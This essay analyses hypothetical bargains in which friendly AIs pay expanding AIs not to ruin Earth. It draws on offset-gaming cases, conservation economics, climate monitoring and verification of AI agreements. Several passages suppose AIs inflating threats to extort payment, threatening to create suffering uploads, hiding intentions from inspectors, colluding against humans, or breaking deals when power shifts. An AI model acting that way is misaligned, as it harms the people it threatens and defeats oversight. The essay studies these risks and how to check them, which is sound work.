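An AI that learns others will pay to protect Earth gains a reason to endanger it. It could plan a dirtier factory than it needs, or build one it doesn't need at all, and charge for not running it. The friendly AIs would then be paying to prevent harm that nobody would have threatened without the prospect of payment.

### Pollution planned for the buyer

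Whether a payment for restraint is an honest sale or extortion depends on the baseline, which is what the seller would have done without a buyer. Suppose an expanding AI wants to run factories that give off 5 units of heat, and the friendly AIs pay it to stay at 2. They have bought 3 units of restraint. If the AI hears about them first and raises its plan to 9, they pay for a cut of 7 units, and 4 of those are extortion because the AI would not have produced them without a buyer.

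Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describe a threat by its effect on the victim. In their example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob decides, the world will probably seem worse to him than if Alice had never existed. But the friendly AIs could say this about an honest polluter too. A better test is whether the harm would happen if the buyer didn't exist. Alice would leave the animals alone if there were no Bob to threaten, while an ordinary expanding AI would heat the oceans even if there were no friendly AIs to pay it.

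This test is harder to apply to an AI that can pollute more at no extra cost. Suppose it can choose between two equally productive designs, one giving off 9 units of heat and the other 2. It might have picked either without a buyer, but with one, it picks the dirty design and asks for money to switch. Nobody can prove that it wouldn't have picked the dirty design anyway, whereas an AI that spends extra to pollute at least leaves evidence. Instead of paying for each unit of heat cut, the friendly AIs could pay a tiny bonus for choosing the clean design, which should be enough because the AI is otherwise indifferent.

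An AI can also extort by doing nothing. If it would have replaced an old furnace next year but keeps it running because a buyer will pay to shut it down, the extra pollution exists only because of the expected payment. An AI might also rewrite its own goals to get paid, so that it sincerely wants Earth's rock. It would then take the planet apart even without a buyer, so the test has to look at what it wanted before it could have expected any money.

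### Plants that made more waste

Something like this seems to have happened with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make a refrigerant called HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let polluters in rich countries meet their obligations by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. A factory earned 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 it destroyed. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying the gas cost the factory less than €1 a credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

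Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year. If its waste gas amounts to 1% of that, the factory can destroy 100 tons and earn 1.17 million credits. At 3%, it earns 3.51 million. At a profit of €10 a credit, the dirtier process brings in an extra €23 million a year.

The scheme's designers had foreseen the danger and set two limits. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level from 2000 to 2004. The credits were calculated using the plant's lowest waste ratio from those years, capped at 3%.

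Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it, and that the scheme's rules seemed to determine how much refrigerant they made. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) found in the plants' own reports that 11 of the 17 plants that had received credits kept their waste ratio at or just above the limit. One plant made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly allowance, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

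Two plants used up their allowance early, and both ran much cleaner until the next allowance began. One of them had never reported a yearly ratio below 1.64% before the scheme, but averaged 1.1% over five months without credits. If it could have run that cleanly all along, it could have avoided producing at least a third of the gas it destroyed for credits.

Two plants are a small sample, and the ratio also varies with a plant's workload and the age of its catalyst, according to *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate body. But the same note reports that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their limit. Evidence from Russia, where a sister scheme operated, is stronger because the limits changed while the plants stayed the same. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large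 projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased their gas production to unprecedented levels.

The scheme as a whole may still have done no harm to the climate. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied twelve plants in China and Mexico that earned credits for about 41,500 tons of the gas. In their middle scenario, about 5,900 of those tons would never have reached the air anyway, so one credit in seven paid for no reduction. But the plants also destroyed about 5,900 tons without earning credits, because the limits on credits stayed fixed while their output would have grown. This balance depends on one expert's guess about that growth. Other guesses give results ranging from a net increase in emissions of 8,000 tons to a net cut of 34,000.

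The scheme's board suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011). The European Union and New Zealand then stopped accepting the credits, and a later version of the rules lowered the ratio eligible for credits to 1%.

The campaign group EIA claims in *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue* that China responded by threatening to release all of its HFC-23 unless Europe lifted the ban. EIA calls this a climate ransom. If its account is right, the baseline test supports only part of that charge. Plants had been releasing the gas before anyone paid them not to, so for most of it China was threatening only to return to that practice. The charge does fit any gas the plants had been making to earn the credits.

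### New polluters

Payments can also attract new polluters. The economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates made this a standard argument for taxing pollution instead of subsidizing its reduction. Both a tax and a subsidy give factories a reason to clean up, but the tax makes factories less profitable and the subsidy makes them more profitable. Suppose ten factories emit 10 units each, and a subsidy persuades each of them to cut to 6. Total pollution falls from 100 to 60. If the subsidy then attracts ten more factories that also emit 6 each, the total rises to 120.

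For Earth, suppose that restraint sells for 9, about what each of the ten sellers got from the joint contract in the earlier example. A newcomer can spend 3 to build a plant big enough to overheat the planet. Running the plant would bring in slightly more than leaving it idle, so the threat to run it is credible, but the income would be far too small to repay the 3. The newcomer would therefore build the plant only if it could sell its restraint, which would give it a profit of 6.

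Others would follow, and each would lower the price a little. In the earlier example, the buyers and sellers shared a gain of 90 equally. If newcomers join on the same terms, entering is profitable until there are 28 sellers, who get about 3.1 each. By then the 18 newcomers have spent 54 on plants that nobody will run, and the friendly AIs' gain has fallen from 8.2 to 3.1.

Knowing the baseline wouldn't stop this. Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, describes a game in which a developer decides whether to build a polluting plant, and the scheme's board then decides whether to grant it credits for cleaning up. The board knows that the plant will exist only because of the credits, and may even have announced that it won't grant them. But once the plant is running, refusing means more pollution, so the board grants the credits, as the developer expected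 when it built the plant. Similarly, friendly AIs that value Earth at 100 would rather pay 9 than lose it, even if they know that the AI they are paying built its plant for the money.

Calel argues that playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because a developer that always builds gets the most it can in every round. He may be too pessimistic, since a board that kept refusing might eventually deter some developers. But the friendly AIs can't build a reputation that way, because refusing to pay could mean losing Earth, while the board can tolerate the emissions from one plant.

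A better approach might be to pay sellers only what restraint costs them. The ten original sellers would get 1 each, and a newcomer would get almost nothing for a useless plant, so it wouldn't build one. For similar reasons, both Calel and Munnings et al. suggest funding the destruction of HFC-23 directly. Paying only costs can work only if the buyers know each seller's cost and the sellers accept a deal with no profit.

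### A buyer who can wait

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) describes a different problem, which can arise even when there is only one seller and neither side has secrets. A buyer who wants a forest left standing already has what he wants until the owner cuts it down. If the owner expects him to pay soon, she leaves the trees alone and waits for the money. But while she waits, he has no reason to pay. If she were certain to cut the trees, he would hurry to pay, but then she would wait for his money instead of cutting.

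Harstad finds that if neither side's behaviour depends on the date, both have to act at random. Let C be the owner's gain from cutting, E the buyer's loss if she does, P the price, and δ the value today of one unit next year. Suppose guarding the forest costs nothing. When P is above C/δ, the buyer pays in any given year with probability

b = C(1 − δ) ÷ δ(P − C),

and if he doesn't, the owner cuts with probability

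c = (1 − δ)P ÷ (E − δP).

The first probability makes the owner indifferent between cutting and waiting, and the second the buyer between paying and waiting. The table applies both to Earth, assuming the seller would gain 10 by ruining it and values next year's resources 5% less than this year's.

| What Earth is worth to the buyer | Price | Buyer pays in a given year | Seller ruins Earth if not paid that year | Earth is eventually safe |
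|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5.3% | 1.2% | 82% |
| 100 | 55 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 505 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the buyer and seller split the gain equally. Earth is much less likely to survive when it is worth ten times as much to the buyer, because the price rises too, and a high price makes the buyer more eager to delay paying. At a price below about 10.5, the seller would rather ruin Earth now than wait a year for the money, so the buyer pays immediately.

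Harstad gives the example of villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins in return for money from a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

Harstad's model fits Earth only in part. An expanding AI whose industry doubles every year isn't leaving the planet alone, so the friendly AIs can't comfortably wait. The danger is that if the expanding AI pauses in the hope of being paid, the friendly AIs may stop hurrying. Harstad also assumes that the buyer can avoid the owner, and says they would agree at once if the owner could force the buyer to negotiate.

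A deadline would solve the problem too. If the owner were sure to cut the trees on a certain day, the buyer would pay before then. Harstad rules this out because both the owner and the buyer would prefer to ignore the deadline when it arrived. An AI that could bind itself to a deadline would be paid promptly, and Earth would survive, but the same ability would make the AI much better at extortion.

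His results also show why a seller might prepare to do more harm. The owner gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, but she gains by making it more profitable to cut, for instance by building roads. In the Earth example, each extra unit of profit from ruining the planet raises the seller's expected income by 1.05 units, compared with 1 if there were no buyer. The buyer's presence adds only slightly to the seller's incentive, but Harstad takes the existing threat as given and leaves out the incentive to create new ones.

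### Who is easiest to threaten

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could undo the gains from trade. They think people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. The friendly AIs seem especially exposed because they care about eight billion people whom others can harm, while an expanding AI that wants only factories and galaxies has nothing comparable to protect. If each successful threat took a quarter of the friendly AIs' remaining wealth, they would have about 24% of the original amount left after five threats.

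Refusing to pay is also dangerous, because someone may carry out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that terrible things may take fewer resources to create than the good things needed to outweigh them. Many moral views also give bad things more weight than good ones, so spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. A seller that no longer had a use for Earth could still threaten to create uploads and make them suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

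They say they haven't studied threats in much depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because researchers fear that spreading the idea will make threats more likely. Their warning rests on argument, since nobody has measured how often such threats would succeed. Having little to take gives the friendly AIs some protection from threats, as it does from robbery, but threatening them might take much less effort than robbing them.

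### Baselines, refusals and permanent rights

The friendly AIs could pay only for cuts below a baseline that dates from before anyone knew about the offer. The HFC-23 scheme tried this, but Munnings and colleagues point out that plants learned about the scheme in 2003 and their output in 2004 still counted towards the baseline, so they had time to inflate it. The friendly AIs might not have a safe date to choose. As soon as an expanding AI met an AI that cared about humans, it could have guessed that payment would be on offer, and it may have been planning for that ever since.

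An old baseline also goes out of date. If industry doubles every year, a three-year-old baseline covers only an eighth of what a seller runs today. The buyers could update it using the average growth of all the AIs, which no single seller controls. They could also set one standard for all sellers, based on the cleanest working factories, so that no seller gained by polluting more than the others.

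Under a strict baseline, sellers go unpaid for some of their real restraint, but they may accept that if the price is high enough. At €10 a credit, an HFC-23 plant that received credits for only a third of the gas it destroyed would still have earned over €3 for each €1 it spent. In the cheapest case for Earth, the price came to about 5,000 times the sellers' cost, so the friendly AIs could set a very strict baseline.

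Newcomers have no history from which to calculate a baseline. The HFC-23 scheme excluded them, which removed the reward for building new plants but left existing plants outside the scheme free to pollute. EIA counts seven or eight such plants in China that kept releasing their gas. The UNFCCC's *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001* describes a compromise the board later considered. It would credit a waste ratio of 1%, or 1.2% if a plant's owner also destroyed the gas from production lines outside the scheme. Sellers could similarly earn a bonus for restraining newcomers.

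The friendly AIs could instead announce that they will never pay anyone who creates a danger in order to sell its removal. A threat can be a bad investment even if it sometimes works. If preparing it costs 3 and success brings 9, it is profitable only if it works more than a third of the time. But if success brings a thousand times the cost, the friendly AIs have to refuse more than 99.9% of the time to make the threat unprofitable.

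All the buyers have to refuse, because the extortionist needs only one frightened friendly AI to pay. If each of the three independently refuses 90% of the time, at least one pays 27% of the time, and the threat that costs 3 loses money on average. If each refuses only 85% of the time, at least one pays 39% of the time, and the threat becomes profitable.

A refusal policy works only if sellers believe it before they build anything, so the friendly AIs need a way to commit to it. They also have to distinguish extortionists from AIs that would pollute even if nobody paid them to stop. If they refuse to pay an AI that really did plan to boil the oceans, they lose a deal that would have saved everyone. The policy also can't deter an AI that has already committed itself to carrying out its threat.

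Paying once for a permanent right would keep the same seller from coming back each year. In Harstad's model, a buyer who rents conservation is never safe, because every year there is a chance that he doesn't pay and the owner cuts the forest. A sale ends that risk, but the buyer then has to guard the forest himself, while an owner who hopes for more rent will guard it for him. In the published version, Harstad (2016) finds that renting is better only when the owner would gain a lot by cutting and the buyer would find the forest expensive to protect. The friendly AIs would meet the second condition, because Earth would be very expensive for them to protect from their much richer rivals.

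A permanent right also has to cover everyone who could ever endanger the planet. If it binds only the ten original sellers, the friendly AIs may have spent most of their money by the time an eleventh AI finishes a plant. One of the ten could also build that plant through a new company, so the contract would have to cover every copy and company that the sellers create.

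## Could the buyers check that restraint is real?

Before paying, the friendly AIs would want to know how much heat and sunlight the Earth receives, which AI is responsible for any change, and what each seller is preparing to do. Existing instruments measure heat and sunlight well enough to detect a fast-growing industry. Tracing a change to one AI is harder, and nobody can yet verify an AI's plans.

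### Heat and daylight

Industry's waste heat can leave the Earth only as infrared, so a very large plant would be easy to spot from orbit. If it gave off a trillion watts over 1,000 square kilometres, it would add 1,000 watts per square metre, about four times what the Earth radiates to space on average. Twenty such plants would use as much energy as humanity does now.

Scientists track the whole planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight Earth absorbs and the infrared it gives off. NASA measures it with CERES, six instruments on four satellites. *State of CERES* (Loeb 2026) puts the average at 1.25 watts per square metre for the ten years to February 2026, up from 0.53 in the first decade of the century. The imbalance has been growing by 0.46 watts per square metre per decade, give or take 0.16. For comparison, humanity's energy use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre,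 and waste heat of 2.4 watts per square metre would warm the Earth by about 0.7 K.

The satellites measure changes much better than totals. NASA's *CERES_EBAF_Ed4.2 and Ed4.2.1 Data Quality Summary* (2025) reports a raw imbalance of about 4.3 watts per square metre, although ocean warming implies only about 0.71. That error is larger than the whole 0.7 K heat allowance. NASA therefore adjusts the satellite figures, within their margins of error, to match the oceans' heat gain, as measured by thousands of drifting floats. The ocean is a good reference because it takes up around 90% of the extra heat, according to *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026).

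*Climate and Radiation Monitoring*, an earlier presentation by Loeb, gives the ocean-based figure an uncertainty of 0.1 watts per square metre. That matches the accuracy *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) called for, though only for an average over several years. Over the whole planet, 0.1 watts per square metre is about 50 trillion watts, or two and a half times humanity's energy use. The friendly AIs therefore couldn't detect a new industry the size of ours from the global total, and would have to look for it plant by plant.

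Comparing the satellites with the floats could also help to show what kind of change is under way.

| Cause | What the instruments would record first |
|---|---|
| Waste heat from fuel or reactors | The ocean gains more heat than arrives from space |
| Greenhouse gases | Less infrared leaves the Earth |
| Dark solar panels | The Earth reflects less sunlight |
| Collectors in front of the Sun | Less sunlight arrives |

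So far the two records agree. Loeb found that their trends from 2005 to 2019 differed by 0.07 watts per square metre per decade, with an uncertainty of 0.29. If the AIs' industry grew to the 0.7 K limit in six years, the gap between the records would widen by more than 2 watts per square metre, which would be easy to detect. If it took a century to add the same heat, the gap would stay within the margin of error. Better statistical methods may shrink that margin. The method in *Improved Global Ocean Heat Content Estimation by Modeling Vertical Spatio-Temporal Dependence* (2026) reduces the uncertainty most for 2004 to 2008, when there were few floats.

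Lost sunlight is easier to measure. Solar monitors in orbit can detect changes of less than one part in 10,000. The Sun's output varies by about one part in 1,000 over its eleven-year cycle, so a faint shadow could be mistaken for a normal dip. A second monitor outside the shadow would distinguish the two.

The friendly AIs would need to look after these instruments. In *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades*, Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues expect that within a decade Libera, an instrument due for launch in 2027, may be the only one of its kind in space. Loeb says there are no plans for anything after it. An AI that can build factories in orbit could easily replace a satellite, but each side may want its own so that neither has to trust the other's readings.

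### Tracing a change to one AI

Suppose the Earth starts to warm too fast and each of the ten sellers blames the other nine. Large sources of heat show up on infrared images, so the friendly AIs could match them to their owners. Gases are harder to trace because the wind spreads and mixes them.

Scientists trace gases by measuring the air at several stations and using a model of the winds to work out where the gas came from. Suppose that each ton from factory X raises the reading at one station by 3 units and at another by 1, while each ton from factory Y raises them by 1 and 3. If the stations read 11 and 9, then

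3x + y = 11 and x + 3y = 9,

so X emitted 3 tons and Y emitted 2. But if the factories stand side by side, the wind carries their gas to both stations in the same proportions. The two equations then contain the same information, and the stations can reveal only the total. The buyers would need a sensor between the factories or a meter inside each one.

Tracing a violation can take years. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing large new amounts of CFC-11, a gas that countries had agreed to stop making because it destroys ozone. The next year, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, but other parts of the world had too few monitoring stations to account for the rest. The emissions had begun rising around 2012, so identifying a region took about seven years. If industry doubled every year,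 it would grow 128-fold in that time. Satellites can now trace large methane leaks to a single site much faster, because methane plumes are visible in infrared images.

Explaining why the planet as a whole is gaining heat is even harder. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth's Energy Imbalance Growing?*, 44 researchers met in March 2026 to discuss why the imbalance had grown so fast. They accepted that the main reason was a darker planet, with less ice and fewer clouds. But warming itself, changes in circulation or changes in airborne particles could all reduce cloud. Loeb lists five possible reasons why climate models fail to reproduce the trend, with what looks like a show of hands beside each. Twelve people thought the models underestimated what was driving the warming, eight chose an unusual response such as a different pattern of sea temperatures, five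 chose inadequate theory, five chose a more sensitive climate, and none chose satellite error.

AIs may understand the climate better than we do, but a seller accused of overheating the Earth could still claim that clouds caused the warming. A contract would be safer if it limited the heat and gas from each plant rather than the Earth's temperature. The sellers would declare their plants, and the buyers would meter them and use satellites to check whether the readings added up to the global total. At the 0.7 K limit, each of the ten sellers could give off about 120 trillion watts. The error in the global total is about 40% of that, so the total might reveal a seller running at twice its allowance but not one that was 10% over. The buyers would have to rely on the meters to detect the smaller excess.

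### How much warning?

The upper ocean warms slowly because water takes a lot of heat. The top 70 metres contain about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ kg of water, and each kilogram needs about 4,000 joules to warm by 1 K. Together that makes 1.03 × 10²³ joules per kelvin. The Earth absorbs 242 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 1.23 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. If industry gave off that much again and all of it went into this layer, the water would warm by 10 K in

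10 × 1.03 × 10²³ ÷ 1.23 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 8.4 million seconds,

which is 97 days.

As the Earth warms, it also loses more heat to space. *Improved Representation of Ocean Heat Content in Energy Balance Models* (2019) describes this with the equation

dH/dt = F − λT,

where H is the extra heat stored, F is the added heating, T is the warming at the surface and λ is the additional heat lost for each degree of warming. The waste-heat formula used earlier implies a λ of about 3.4 watts per square metre per kelvin. If we ignore the deep ocean, H is just the heat capacity of the top layer times T, and we can solve the equation.

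| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Time to warm by 10 K without losses | With losses to space |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 days | about 105 days |
| 1% | 27 years | never, because warming stops at about 0.7 K |

At 1%, the water would warm by about 0.3 K in the first year and come close to the full 0.7 K after five.

The calculation probably overestimates how long people on land would have. The atmosphere has only about a twentieth of the heat capacity of the top 70 metres of ocean, so air around the factories would heat up well before the sea did. But some heat would sink into deeper water and slow the warming at the surface.

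At the higher level of heating, today's satellite reports would arrive too late. In May 2026, Loeb presented data that ended in February. During a delay like that, the sea could warm by about 7 K, though ordinary thermometers would already have shown it warming by a tenth of a degree a day. Measuring the heat more precisely would hardly help once the plants are running at that level.

But somebody has to build the plants first, which gives more warning if industry grows gradually. The next table shows how long it would take to reach the 0.7 K limit once the waste heat became noticeable. The smaller threshold for noticing it, 0.1 watts per square metre, is the uncertainty of the ocean-based figure. The larger one, 0.5 watts, is roughly how much a single year can differ from the average. In 2023, for example, the imbalance reached 1.8 watts per square metre, according to Mauritsen and colleagues.

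| Industry doubles every | Warning if 0.1 W/m² is noticeable | Warning if only 0.5 W/m² is noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23 years | 11 years |
| 1 year | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 month | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |

With monthly doubling, the smaller threshold is no use, because reaching that accuracy takes several years of averaging. The friendly AIs would have to count plants instead.

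Detecting waste heat late is also less disastrous than detecting a long-lived gas late. By the same equation, the top layer of the ocean would lose half of its extra warmth about 16 months after the plants stopped, while carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet for centuries.

### Looking inside another AI

A hundred days is very little time to respond, so the buyers would like to know beforehand whether a seller plans to switch on its plants. They might ask to inspect its code, chips or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine how it behaves).

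Most research on this kind of inspection is about governments that don't trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one country could check what another was doing with its AI data centres. The inspected country declares which models, data and code it has used. Inspectors then check that the declaration is true and look for undeclared data centres.

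Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to do this. The three technical ones are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. If each independently had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss one violation in 64. But whistleblowing and interviews depend on people, and an expanding AI may not employ any. The remaining four would miss one in 16. Even that may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to be unreliable until researchers have solved a long list of problems.

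If everything worked, the inspectors would know which programs had run on the chips and whether those programs had passed an agreed test. They might not know whether the test measured the right thing. Baker and colleagues treat that as a separate unsolved problem, and their methods cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, while deciding to boil the oceans might take far less computing.

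Intentions are harder to check than heat because they needn't leave any physical trace. Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for a power station from material for a bomb by how enriched the uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would have no comparable way to tell permitted computations from forbidden ones. No one can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its weights either. Even a seller that intends to hold back today may change its mind next year, and an inspection report about its old intentions would then be worthless.

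Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They agree that many of the ideal methods don't exist yet, but argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for them. A seller might refuse access for fear of exposing its secrets, like the country that kept inspectors away from its army. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes easing that fear by adding a mechanism to AI chips. It would act as a trusted third party, checking compliance without revealing everything else, and its design would be public so both sides could examine it. Friendly AIs might accept the same mechanism on their own chips, since the sellers will want evidence that the buyers can pay.

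The British research agency ARIA has backed work that comes closer to a bargain between AIs with nearly £50 million. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a programme to let AI agents make secure contracts with each other, using two kinds of tool. Programmable cryptography can prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware is practical today but gives weaker guarantees. With these tools, an agent might show another its code, or bind itself to a future action in a way the other can check.

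ARIA thinks this work can make progress even with misaligned agents, which is encouraging for buyers who have to deal with sellers indifferent to people. But the document is a research plan, and a contract for Earth would depend on some of its open questions, such as how an agent can tell that a sensor reading is authentic. ARIA suggests a contest in which a robot must prove that it performed a physical action. It also warns that AIs skilled in cryptography might collude against humans.

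The buyers could rely less on judging intentions if the contract limited what the sellers build as well as what they emit. Suppose all the industrial plants on Earth, running at full power, could give off heat equal to only 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. A seller that changed its mind would have to build more plants first, and construction on that scale is visible from orbit. Even if every seller broke the agreement and industry doubled every year, it would take about three years to build enough to warm the Earth by 6 K. Whether that warning would save anyone depends on what the buyers could do to a seller they caught.

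## What would make both sides keep the agreement?

If a friendly AI catches a seller cheating, no court can make the seller pay damages, and no payment could bring back a dead biosphere anyway. So the agreement will last only if each side always expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### A deal that enforces itself

Suppose that each year the seller gives up c to keep Earth livable, a livable Earth is worth v to the buyer, and the buyer pays p at the end of the year. Both sides value next year's resources at d times this year's. If either breaks its promise, the deal ends and Earth is lost.

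The seller will hold back if it expects to receive at least c. The buyer is tempted at the end of the year, when it has already had its year of livable Earth and could keep the money. If it pays, it gains v − p in every later year, which is worth d(v − p)/(1 − d) today. It therefore pays if p is no more than that amount, which simplifies to p ≤ dv. Both sides keep the deal if

c ≤ p ≤ dv.

If c is 1, v is 10 and d is 0.95, any price from 1 to 9.5 will do.

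That assumes the seller gains nothing extra by breaking the deal. Now suppose it can use up the Earth at the start of any year for a one-off gain of G. Its surplus from all the payments to come is (p − c)/(1 − d), which has to be at least G. The price must then satisfy

c + (1 − d)G ≤ p ≤ dv.

The table keeps c at 1 and v at 10.

| Value of next year's resources, d | Lowest price if G is 100 | Highest price the buyer will keep paying | Largest G the deal can survive |
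|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11 | 9.0 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 9.5 | 170 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 9.9 | 890 |

Patience helps because the seller weighs a single gain from breaking the deal against an endless series of payments. But in a race, the gain might last, since a seller that secretly keeps growing for a month while the others pause could stay ahead for good. If breaking the deal brings it an extra g every year, the lowest price becomes c + g, however patient it is.

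Friendly AIs would also hate to carry out a threat to end the deal forever. If a seller ran one furnace too many, the buyers would probably rather forgive it than lose the planet, and the seller knows this. Smaller penalties are easier to believe. If an excess furnace earns the seller 1 and the buyers catch half of such violations, they could withhold 2 for each one they catch, so that the seller gains nothing on average by cheating.

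Paying several sellers gives each of them a reason to watch the others. Suppose the buyers pay ten sellers 6 a year each, and stop paying all of them if Earth is ruined. If d is 0.95, each seller's future surplus is worth 100, so the other nine would lose a total of 900 if one seller ruined Earth. They would have good reason to stop that seller, although each might prefer to leave the fighting to the other eight.

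### When power shifts

This assumes that next year's bargain looks like this year's. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how a deal can fail even when both sides want it and neither has secrets. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may still fight, because neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

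A change in strength can have the same effect. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of it and give the winner the rest. Each has an even chance of winning now, but from next year A's chance will be 80%. If B fights now, it can expect 45 a year. If B waits, A could expect 72 a year from fighting, so B can count on at most 28 a year from then on. A would promise B 45 a year to keep the peace, but B wouldn't believe it, because next year A will be strong enough to demand more. Even if A gave B the entire 100 this year, B would do better to attack, provided it values next year's income at more than about 76% of this year's.

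*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down. This happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If both sides are very patient and a war would destroy a fraction x of everything, a shift of more than x/(1 − x) in the odds of winning is enough to make bargaining fail.

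| Share that a war would destroy | Shift in the odds that breaks the deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

The gunslingers' problem fits the same formula if we define the shift as the difference between a side's odds of winning when it strikes first and its odds when the other side strikes first.

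Powell thinks this explains some long wars better than secrecy does. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then, as Fearon observed, the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, so ignorance doesn't explain well why they haven't settled. This suggests that letting AIs read each other's plans wouldn't be enough to keep the peace, though it doesn't prove that the fighters feared broken promises.

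Fast growth makes large shifts in power more likely, though two AIs' odds stay the same if they grow at the same rate. If they start equal and one doubles in size every six months while the other takes a year, the first is twice as large after a year. In Skaperdas's formula, with m = 2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, as in the example above. The friendly AIs are already so weak that their odds can't fall much further. Shifts among the ten sellers are more dangerous, because a seller that expects a rival to overtake it may break the agreement before that happens.

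The sellers also have to worry that the buyers will stop paying. The friendly AIs would have nothing left to pay for once they had built a shield for Earth, or once the sellers had moved into space and lost interest in the planet. If everyone knew this would happen in year 20, the buyers wouldn't pay for that year, so the sellers would stop holding back when it began. The payment for year 19 would then protect nothing, so the buyers wouldn't make that one either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal would fail from the start.

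An uncertain end is less harmful. If there is a 10% chance each year that the buyers will stop needing the seller, the seller values next year's payment at 0.855 (0.95 × 0.9) of this year's. With G at 100, the lowest price the seller would accept rises from 6 to 15.5. That is more than a year of livable Earth is worth to the buyers, but they might still agree, because they would expect to pay for only about ten years and then keep the Earth without paying.

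Payment can shift power too. A seller that receives factories grows stronger and may then demand more. Powell gives the example of handing over territory that has military value, such as the Golan Heights. He also describes a later model by Fearon in which small concessions lead to further concessions but not to war, as long as each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Giving up a mountain pass could change those odds all at once. For an AI, receiving a weapon design might have the same effect, so the friendly AIs have a reason to be careful about paying with technology.

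### Keeping the balance

A shift in power may be easier to prevent if it is visible. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes an argument by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro that if everyone can see a state investing in arms that take time to build, the threat of attack will deter the investment. War would then require some uncertainty about what the other side is building. The threat of attack might also deter the building of factories that satellites can see. But a better algorithm could make an AI much stronger without any construction.

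Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that great powers could keep an agreement by growing in proportion to one another and retaliating against small violations. It says this requires that each side can observe the other's strength, that no single violation can be decisive, and that both sides care enough about the future. The Cold War treaties that limited nuclear weapons worked roughly like this. One of them also limited missile defences, so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less reason to attack.

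The case for sharing power depends partly on what the parties want. In Forethought's example, two powers control 10 units of resources each. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 or with 1. If a power values each tenfold increase in its resources equally, that gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100, so it would much prefer an even split of 5,000 each. But a seller that values every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5, so it would slightly prefer the gamble to the split.

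### Instalments, deposits and hostages

Paying weekly instead of yearly reduces what a seller can lose if the buyers cheat from a year's pay to a week's, and raises the highest price the buyers will keep paying from 9.5 to almost 10. But shorter instalments don't reduce G, the seller's one-off gain from cheating. If G is 100, the seller still needs a surplus of about 5 a year to make up for it.

A deposit does offset G. Suppose the seller hands a third party assets worth 100 and loses them if it breaks the deal. It then gains nothing by using up the Earth, so it would accept little more than its cost of 1 a year to hold back, instead of 6. The sellers can afford large deposits. But when industry doubles every year, a seller that locks up idle metal gives up a lot of growth, so the deposit should be working factories that keep growing in the third party's care.

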